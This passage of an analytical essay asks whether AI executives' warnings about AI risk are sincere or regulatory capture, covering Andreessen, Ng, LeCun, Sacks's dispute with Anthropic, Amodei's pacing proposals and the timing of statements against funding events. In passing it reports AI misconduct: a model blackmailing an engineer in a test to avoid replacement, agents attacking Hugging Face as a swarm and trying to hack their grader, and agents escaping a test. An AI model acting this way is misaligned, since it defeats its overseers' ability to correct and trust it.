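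The profiteers' influence often shows in the details of a rule. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required scrubbers on new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and their worry about pollution was justified. Eastern mines wanted to keep customers who might have switched to cleaner coal from the West, and the rule helped them because plants that needed scrubbers anyway had less reason to switch.

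Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government protected a small cartel of approved AI vendors from start-ups and open-source software. He added that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to attack AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt had voiced the same suspicion that spring in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She accused Sam Altman of using panic as marketing, but thought campaigners such as Tristan Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky were worse because panic was their actual product. Being paid to warn about a danger is weak evidence against anyone, since nearly everyone who works full-time on a danger, such as a fire inspector,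 is paid to do it.

Andreessen's argument supports the exploitation claim without assuming any coordination. It doesn't support the invention claim, because the bootleggers depend on Baptists who already believe alcohol is harmful. It also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since Sunday closing laws would enrich bootleggers whether or not alcohol did any harm. Andreessen addresses the danger separately, calling the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error" because software is not alive and has no motives. Seymour, writing from the left, makes the same point by comparing AI to a thermostat. The objection to both is that a system can do damage without having motives.

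### Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and the teaching company Coursera, gave a fuller list of incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch. He wrote that companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release open models, and that some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to excite investors. He added that fear is an easy way to get attention, lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours, and can create customers for firms that sell help with complying with new rules.

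Ng then described how someone could become an alarmist without ever lying. A person says something mild about AI's dangers, receives praise or attention, and makes a stronger statement next time. After a few such steps, the person keeps going to stay consistent with earlier statements. This explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to someone who wins applause by promising cures, so we can't use it to tell which of two confident speakers has drifted from the evidence.

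He seems to have seen the difficulty. After listing the motives, he wrote that those behind "any specific person's actions are hard to guess", and that he prefers to argue about a policy's effects, such as whether it would stifle open source, which he said he strongly favours. Arguing about effects is good advice, though it is hard to reconcile with his calling other people's warnings "fear mongering" in the same letter.

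Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but disagrees with both about the risk of extinction from AI. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he wrote that AI doomism was becoming "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", with an omnipotent being that does not exist, as Techdirt recorded. That October he accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture AI regulation, and told Hinton and Bengio that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. LeCun did not use Yandle's terms, but his argument treats the executives as bootleggers and Hinton and Bengio as Baptists.

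LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, when Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to Anthropic's report that hackers had used Claude for espionage. He told Murphy that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating the senator. There is still no omnipotent AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable than the chatbots of 2023, and people could find them alarming without believing that AI would become omnipotent.

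### Sacks against Anthropic

The charge came close to being government policy in October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published a talk from a conference in Berkeley in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He argued that people could live with the creature only if they admitted it was real, and that companies should be open about what they were building. On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

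The quarrel stemmed from SB 53, a Californian law passed that September with Anthropic's support. The law requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety protocols, and protects whistleblowers. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard and backed a state law only because Congress was slow. He also said simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups, and he compared the disclosures to the labels on food and medicine. He thought modest rules now might prevent a restrictive reaction like the one the nuclear industry had suffered.

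A week later Amodei published his own statement. According to 404 Media, he said Anthropic had supported SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the largest developers. He also quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly, listed Anthropic's work with the government, and denied that the company's models were politically biased.

The revenue threshold matters a great deal to Sacks's case. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs any company $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with $20 million, which would probably put it out of business, as Sacks feared. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and the smallest firm covered pays 2% of revenue. The burden then falls mostly on companies that are already large.

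Sacks could make the narrower charge that SB 53 helped Anthropic against companies of its own size. A company can profit from a law that makes its rivals do what it already does, which economists call raising rivals' costs, and Anthropic already published safety protocols. It was the only major AI company to back SB 53, and OpenAI said only after the law had passed that it could "live with it". If the law had helped all large companies, more of them should have wanted it. The evidence therefore fits the narrower charge better than the claim that the law protected large companies from start-ups. It also fits the explanation that Anthropic supported the law because it thought the law was right.

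Sacks had another objection, which does not depend on motive. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported his view that differing state laws would form a "patchwork" that slows American companies while China catches up. For example, a start-up that is exempt in California might not be exempt in another state. That would be a reason for a single national law, which Clark said he wanted.

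As more people joined in, the accusation shifted from commercial motives to ideological ones. Sacks wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, blamed an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was allied with the left and angry at losing influence. In Yandle's terms, a company that wants to impose its politics on the country is a Baptist, while one that wants to shut out competitors is a bootlegger. A company could be both, but showing that it has an ideology doesn't prove that it has a commercial strategy. If anything, an ideological motive makes its warnings more likely to be sincere.

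### From "cartel" to "hoax"

In September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay that Sacks could use to support the accusation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay, although Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and Musk had sided with Sacks in 2025 when Sacks attacked Hoffman's defence of the company.

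Competitors who agree to produce less appear to be forming a cartel, which American antitrust law forbids. Amodei wrote that it would help for the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least make them possible. Sacks replied that the companies were using antitrust law as a pretext to "form a cartel". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also asked why companies needed Washington's permission to slow down. This was a fair challenge, because an agreement to slow down looks the same whether the companies fear extinction or price competition. A company that slowed down alone would give stronger evidence of its sincerity than one that offers to slow down if everyone else does, because it would be giving up much more. The companies' usual reply is that a less careful rival would then take the lead.

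The conservative columnist Erick Erickson made the case at greater length in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). His best point was that Amodei's essay asked for audits but did not mention legal liability for harm. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, whereas liability grows with what a product does. Erickson then disclosed that Claude had written nearly all of the column and had concluded that the events looked like "a well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture". Claude's conclusion is not independent evidence, because it was summarizing threads that Erickson had asked it to pull together.

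Karpf, who distrusts the companies from the other side, named a different advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may well like everyone to slow down. Amodei's requests had grown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he wrote that Anthropic had so far sought measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips because nothing stronger had seemed possible. By November he wanted speed limits on AI that improves itself. Over the same period the technology became more capable and Anthropic took the lead, so either fear or advantage would explain the change. The design of the limits would be better evidence. Limits on only the most advanced systems would restrict the leader most and let others catch up. If every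 company had to keep to its present pace, the leader would stay ahead.

On 14 September, President Donald Trump went further than Sacks and made a different argument. In a series of posts, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and declared himself "the Hoax Buster". He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, supported him. During an interview at a conference that day, Jensen Huang of Nvidia put Trump on speakerphone, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed.

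Trump's question undermines Sacks's accusation. Regulatory capture is profitable by definition, and executives who ask for rules that would bankrupt them are either foolish or frightened. If Trump's premise is right, Amodei's request would be one of the most expensive ways a company leader could show that he believes his own warnings. The words "if strongly implemented" leave room for both Trump and Sacks to be right, because a company might ask for strict rules while expecting mild ones. Neither of them seems to have made that argument.

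Their allies instead alleged a plot. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". He later questioned the timing of alarming research as well. This repeats the coordination claim, which the known contacts around Coxon's post do not support.

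Trump largely dropped the "hoax" claim he had used in September to justify opposing strict AI rules, but his opposition barely changed. By the end of September, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Trump Handlers Cut Event*, he was cutting short a session with the press when a reporter began to challenge him on the claim. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him in early November as saying, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Both November statements imply that AI carries some real risk.

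Sacks's version lasted longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei outlined a federal law and said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside the company. Two days later The Patriot Post, in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), asked who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposed.

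### Do warnings bring regulation or prevent it?

The promoters of AI and the present-harm critics both call the warnings self-serving, but they describe opposite results. Sacks and Andreessen say the warnings produce regulation, while Kayser-Bril and Emily Bender say they divert attention from the regulation that people need. Both sides could be right, but about different rules. A legislature frightened of rogue AI might pass a new law requiring safety reports from large developers and never address discrimination in hiring.

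| Rule or proposal | Did warnings win a rule that shuts out rivals? | Did warnings divert a rule on present harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 (Anthropic opposed it; the Senate removed it) | Partly: states stayed free to pass laws that Anthropic liked | No: states also stayed free to regulate present harms |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Hardly for start-ups, which are exempt; perhaps for large rivals | Possibly: it covers safety reports and whistleblowers, not discrimination |
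| 90-day government review of new models, 2026 (Trump weakened it) | No: industry leaders opposed it | No sign of it |
| Amodei's pacing plan, 2026 | Possibly: it could preserve Anthropic's lead | Possibly: the September essay left out liability |

Anthropic, the company best known for frightening warnings, fought the ten-year ban, and this is the hardest case for the diversion theory to explain. The ban would have stopped states from regulating AI in any way, including through laws on deepfakes or biased software. A cynic can answer that Anthropic only wanted to keep SB 53 possible, but its opposition also protected the states' power to pass the laws that present-harm critics want.

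The evidence also varies by year, so supporters of either theory can find a year that fits. In 2023 European leaders repeated the warnings and also praised voluntary rules, which fits Kayser-Bril's theory. In 2025 California turned similar worries into binding law, which fits Sacks's theory better, although the law bound the companies that gave the warnings. In autumn 2026 the warnings prompted demands for strict laws, while the White House settled on an accord of voluntary commitments.

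AI companies also took different positions on SB 53, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI accepted with little enthusiasm. Some of the disagreement between the two theories comes from talking about these companies as if they had one policy.

Both sides ask who writes the rules and what the rules omit, and the answers are in the text of a bill, whatever its sponsors believe. A trade union could have made Erickson's complaint about liability, and *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) reaches a similar position from the left. Noah thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but he does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

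### The accusers' own interests

Financial interests are as much a reason to distrust the accusation as to distrust the warnings. Andreessen invests in the start-ups that he says regulation would crush, but also in OpenAI, one of the large companies that capture would supposedly protect. Huang's company would lose sales in a slowdown, or under the tighter controls on exports to China that Amodei has asked for. When LeCun first accused the executives of capture, his employer was giving away its models and had more to lose than almost anyone from rules against doing so. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, but he also joined the board of Amazon in 2024, when it was already one of Anthropic's largest investors. He therefore has interests on both sides, which may make his caution about motives easier to trust.

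Anthropic's defenders also have interests. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" during the 2025 dispute, is a partner at an investment firm that he said holds a stake in it. He is also a large donor to the Democratic Party, and Sacks brought that up instead of answering what he said.

Yandle's model fits opponents of regulation as well as it fits supporters, though Andreessen's essay applies it only to supporters. Some opponents sincerely believe that open models spread power and that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that new medicines could prevent. Others own shares in AI companies. The two groups oppose the same rules without coordinating, and the believers' arguments give the shareholders a respectable reason to do so.

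None of this shows that the accusers are wrong. An investor can be right that a badly drafted law would kill start-ups, and the argument about fixed costs is equally sound whoever makes it. But several of the accusers can also help shape the rules. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sit with Sacks on the President's science council. Sacks has endorsed an election operation of more than $100 million against candidates who favour tougher regulation. In May 2026 the White House was worried enough about Anthropic's Mythos model to consider reviewing new models for 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long in frontier AI, and in June Trump signed a weaker order.

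## What company leaders said and when they said it

If company leaders voice their fears when it benefits them, as proponents of the exploitation claim believe, the dates of their statements should show it. In one version of the claim, alarm should peak when a company is raising money, because a frightening product looks powerful. In a rival version, alarm should fade as a company grows, because a small firm needs attention and recruits, while a large one has more to lose from a ban. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have talked about AI in public for long enough that both predictions can be checked against their statements.

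### Altman's changes of tone

In February 2015, about ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman opened his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to arrive but less likely to kill everyone. That June he told a conference that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he added that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research. Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he had a financial interest in start-ups doing well, but he had no AI model to sell.

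By early 2023, Sam Altman was warning that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us", one of the warnings Techdirt collected from those months. *Governance of superintelligence*, which he and two colleagues published for OpenAI in May, called for strong public oversight and then explained why OpenAI was building the technology at all. The first reason it gave was that the technology would lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today". About a week later, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

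Altman's tone then lightened. In November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only harm it specified was disruption to jobs. In June 2025 he published "The Gentle Singularity", in which he imagined people solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* accused him of convenient timing here too, calling the essay a "strategically-timed counternarrative" to growing anxiety about AI, including Amodei's warnings about jobs.

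The optimism was never complete. Fortune (2025) reported that six weeks after the essay, Altman agreed with almost all of the podcaster Theo Von's doubts about AI, though he still offered a hopeful vision. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks as Microsoft Unveils ‘Humanist AI’* reported that OpenAI was asking for shared precautions against superintelligence that November.

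On 6 April 2026, Altman argued that superintelligence was so big that America needed a "New Deal". Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* that critics called OpenAI's proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". On 10 April, someone attacked Altman's home with a firebomb. The suspect had written that he feared AI would cause human extinction, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). That afternoon, Altman wrote that the fear was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric".

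In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Casey Newton found Altman's appeal for calm hollow. He pointed out that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that the appeal itself used some of the same language. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the executives had been honest about the danger but objected to their surprise at being believed. Altman made the appeal in response to an attack, so its timing is little evidence of strategy.

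OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer calm that spring. In March, a commentary in Fortune (2026) had criticized Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang for attaching a threat to every promise and then wondering why people were slow to adopt AI. Within days of the attack, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and a belief that a few powerful people should control AI, Platformer reported. She promised that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also asked the industry to tone down its talk (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering share sales at the time, so if fear helps sell shares, OpenAI was giving up an effective way to attract investors.

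Altman took a middle position through the summer. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, he promised widespread flourishing but wrote that it was "not guaranteed". TechRadar found its language much softer than that of "The Gentle Singularity", which had described digital superintelligence as close. On 2 September, before addressing a summit of technology ministers, he said, "I don't want to go too doomer here." He told the ministers that OpenAI's people were "the pragmatic centrists", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

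Twelve days later, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Altman was warning of two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. In the meantime, Jacob Coxon had resigned and Amodei had called for a slowdown.

Altman had been voicing his fear of concentrated power since at least April, and he repeated it on a podcast in August, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reported. That fear matches Dresser's complaint about Anthropic almost exactly. Because it counts against his main rival, voicing it is what the exploitation claim predicts, even if he believes it. His warning about losing control is harder to explain that way, because it counts against OpenAI as much as anyone.

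### Amodei's optimism and his return to warning

Anthropic already had a reputation for gloom when Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. The 14,000-word essay described how good the world could become if AI went well, including by curing diseases, and he wrote it partly to answer people who called him a doomer. Anthropic was raising money at the time, and Amazon invested another $4 billion six weeks later. Publishing such an optimistic essay then would have been an odd choice if Amodei thought fear was the way to win over investors.

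His best-known warning of 2025 was a forecast about jobs rather than a doom warning. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In January 2026 he returned to the subject of catastrophe in a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", and wrote, "Humanity needs to wake up." The call for a slowdown followed in September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time, he wrote, could not deceive or act coherently, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm, sacrificing themselves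 for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them.

Outsiders can partly check these reasons. The Hugging Face attack did happen, and in November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Such evidence could well make an honest person more worried, though Anthropic's new lead also gave Amodei a selfish reason.

This essay contains both promises and warnings, so it doesn't fit some critics' description of them as two alternating phases. It opens by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and create "a world of abundance". OpenAI's 2023 document and Altman's joke about great companies also combine the two, though the emphasis changes from year to year.

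On 30 November, Amodei attached numbers to his request. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

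Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, was scornful. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but now thought 85 was nearer. If, as Häggström supposes, six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself, the 14-day waiting periods add up to 84 days. That is a small concession from a company whose leader fears losing control of the technology. But a company that only wanted to sound cautious could have avoided making a measurable promise, and the six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a close race.

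Amodei is unusually open about how a reputation for responsibility helps his company. In the November essay, he wrote that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top". A critic could cite the essay as clear evidence that Amodei knows caution brings commercial benefits. But he also says he means to use those benefits to spread safer methods, so his pursuit of them does not show whether he cares more about the benefits or about safety.

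### Musk's pause and his new company

The strongest timing evidence for the exploitation claim comes from Musk. On 22 March 2023, he signed the open letter asking every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI, which now makes the Grok models, 13 days earlier, and he announced it publicly that July. A pause would have held OpenAI back but barely affected xAI, which had no model to pause.

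This is strong evidence that Musk stood to gain from the letter, but weaker evidence about why he signed it. In 2014 he had said that building AI was like "summoning the demon". In 2015 he gave $10 million to launch the work of the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the letter, and in 2021 his foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in funding, as Techdirt noted. He voiced his fear nine years before xAI existed, so he is unlikely to have invented it to help the company, though founding xAI does show that he was willing to build what he feared.

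Musk was still asking for a slowdown in September 2026. SpaceX had absorbed xAI by then and had sold shares to the public in June, so he no longer needed time to enter the business, though he still had stronger competitors.

### The executives who gained most and warned least

In December 2024 Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. He reasoned that if talking about extinction helped the industry, the people who gained most from the AI boom would have done it often. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Nvidia's value had risen about eightfold, to $3.4 trillion, in the two years since ChatGPT appeared.

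Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of a giant technology firm who said outright that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and his successor Andy Jassy wrote to shareholders about AI's benefits without mentioning extinction. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google did say that humanity might one day lose control of the technology. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but Nadella did not.

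Lovely also thought that Altman and Amodei had grown more cheerful as their companies grew, and he blamed pressure from investors and lawyers and, above all, the prospect of regulation. His survey is good evidence that the technology industry as a whole does not promote fear. It is weaker evidence about Altman and Amodei, because Nvidia could sell chips to anyone building AI, whatever people thought of the danger, while a young company may have needed dramatic warnings to raise money and hire researchers.

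The largest tech companies have since changed their vocabulary more than their message. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who promised "humanist" superintelligence that would serve people, Outlook Business reported. Suleyman has also predicted that AI will automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, a forecast that serves Microsoft's interests as a seller of office software. Meta named its AI research arm for superintelligence, though Zuckerberg had played down the danger. Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that the underlying risk was pretty high but he expected humanity to rally against it. Amazon now has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can profit from either company's message without repeating it. In September 2026, Huang agreed with President Trump that people were too alarmed. But Google,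 Meta and Nvidia joined that autumn's White House accord and agreed to hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in December, which commits them to checks but not to any view about extinction.

### How often a warning falls near a sale

The table sets nine prominent statements beside a company founding, funding round, product release or share offering.

| Date | Statement | Tone | Commercial event | Gap |
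|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman's blog post on machine intelligence | Alarm | OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | About 10 months |
| 22 March 2023 | Musk signs the pause letter | Alarm | xAI's incorporation, 9 March | 13 days |
| 30 May 2023 | Altman and Amodei sign the extinction statement | Alarm | Anthropic's $450 million round, 23 May | 7 days |
| 23 September 2024 | Altman, "The Intelligence Age" | Promise | OpenAI's $6.6 billion round, 2 October | 9 days |
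| 11 October 2024 | Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" | Promise | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October | 11 days |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman, "The Gentle Singularity" | Promise | OpenAI's o3-pro, 10 June | Same day |
| 26 January 2026 | Amodei, "The Adolescence of Technology" | Alarm | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 10 days |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Alarm | Anthropic's share offering, 19 November | 68 days |
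| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's sequel | Alarm | Anthropic's share offering, 19 November | 11 days |

Seven of the nine fall within two weeks of the event beside them, which looks damning until one asks how many ordinary days would pass the same test. Suppose a company has a release or a funding round every two months, or about every 61 days. If "near" means within two weeks on either side, each event makes 28 days suspicious:

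28 / 61 ≈ 0.46

About 46% of all days are near an event, so a leader who chose dates at random would appear to have timed a statement to an event almost half the time.

Real companies can be busier than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 5 March. Of the 84 days from the first release to the last, 56 (67%) were within two weeks of a release. The share is a little lower when events coincide. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round and released Claude Opus 4.8 on the same day in May, so the same four weeks would look suspicious for both events.

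Excluding the one from 2015, when Altman had no AI company, four of the five remaining warnings are near an event. Random dates would produce four or more out of five about 14% of the time using the 46% figure, and nearly half the time using OpenAI's 67%. All three promises are also near an event, which would happen by chance about 10% of the time at the lower rate. The promises therefore look slightly more suspicious than the warnings, but nine statements are too few to support much of a conclusion, and a different selection could easily reverse the result.

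In April 2026, David Sacks claimed that Anthropic publishes alarming findings alongside its releases. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public. Sacks co-hosts the All-In Podcast, and the listing for its episode *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026) included the question of whether that decision was "serious or marketing stunt".

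Sacks is right about the pattern. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 together with a report that the model had tried, in a fictional test, to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real (quoted in Willison 2026). So Anthropic's staff did want to alarm people, but the researcher named policymakers as the audience, not customers.

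Another, more ordinary explanation for the pattern is that companies test a model before they release it and publish the results at release. Since January 2026, California law has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report no later than the release. A company that withheld alarming results until after the release would be hiding a danger from its customers. Sacks's case would be stronger if he could show that Anthropic had held back an old finding until a launch, or had skipped its usual tests when it had nothing to sell.

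Neither prediction about alarm fits the evidence well. Altman published one of his most optimistic essays nine days before OpenAI's $6.6 billion round, and Amodei wrote his own optimistic essay while Anthropic was seeking investment. But Amodei's dark essay of January 2026 came 17 days before a $30 billion round, so alarm does not put investors off either. A defender of the exploitation claim can answer that leaders sell hope one year and fear the next. That may be true, but then any tone before a funding round counts as a sales pitch, and the claim no longer predicts which tone leaders will use.

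The idea that leaders sound less alarmed as their companies grow fits Altman from 2023 to mid-2025, and Lovely reasonably saw this pattern in both Altman and Amodei in 2024. But it doesn't fit 2026, when Amodei asked for a slowdown in September even though Anthropic, worth $965 billion in May, had more to lose than ever. Altman's record fits a weaker version of the exploitation claim better than it fits either prediction. He seems to stress whichever part of a long-held view suits his audience.

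### Two statements on the same Monday

Amodei published his sequel on the morning of 30 November 2026. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant giving up human control of the future. The timing might seem to support the coordination claim. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted that it was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release and called Altman and Amodei arch-enemies.

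Their proposals differed. Amodei wanted waiting periods before a model helps to build its successors. OpenAI wanted thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would have to demonstrate enough safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested this a week earlier, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also noted that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

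Rivalry explains the shared date at least as well as a plan does. When one company announces that it has delayed a model for safety, a competitor has reason to publicize its own caution, as OpenAI did by reminding people that it had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost". Seven months earlier, OpenAI's revenue chief had been telling staff to beat Anthropic with a positive message, an unlikely instruction if the two companies were running a joint campaign. Technology leaders have also long disagreed about such warnings. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought Facebook researchers to help. Amodei does want companies to coordinate, but on the pace of development, and he says so publicly.

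Altman's change between 2 and 14 September is still the hardest to interpret. He may have noticed that the public was frightened and adjusted what he said, or he may have thought harder about losing control of AI after OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test. Either could have led him to write the same posts on the same days, so only what he wrote privately before Coxon resigned could show which explanation is right.

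## Two models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A company that withholds a finished model gives up the revenue from it, so the decision should be a costlier signal of concern than publishing an essay about the danger. Critics often see marketing instead, and the two cases they cite most are OpenAI's refusal to release the full GPT-2 in February 2019 and Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, treats both as a marketing strategy of "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, coined the phrase in the 1970s to describe how IBM's salespeople made customers nervous about buying his own company's products. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now spread fear about their own products so that the public will trust only the makers to control them.

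OpenAI was worried about fake news and spam, and Anthropic about hacking. Neither company said its model might kill everyone, so the two cases can't settle whether warnings of extinction are true. But outsiders were eventually able to check both companies' warnings, which nobody can yet do with warnings of extinction.

### GPT-2's nine months

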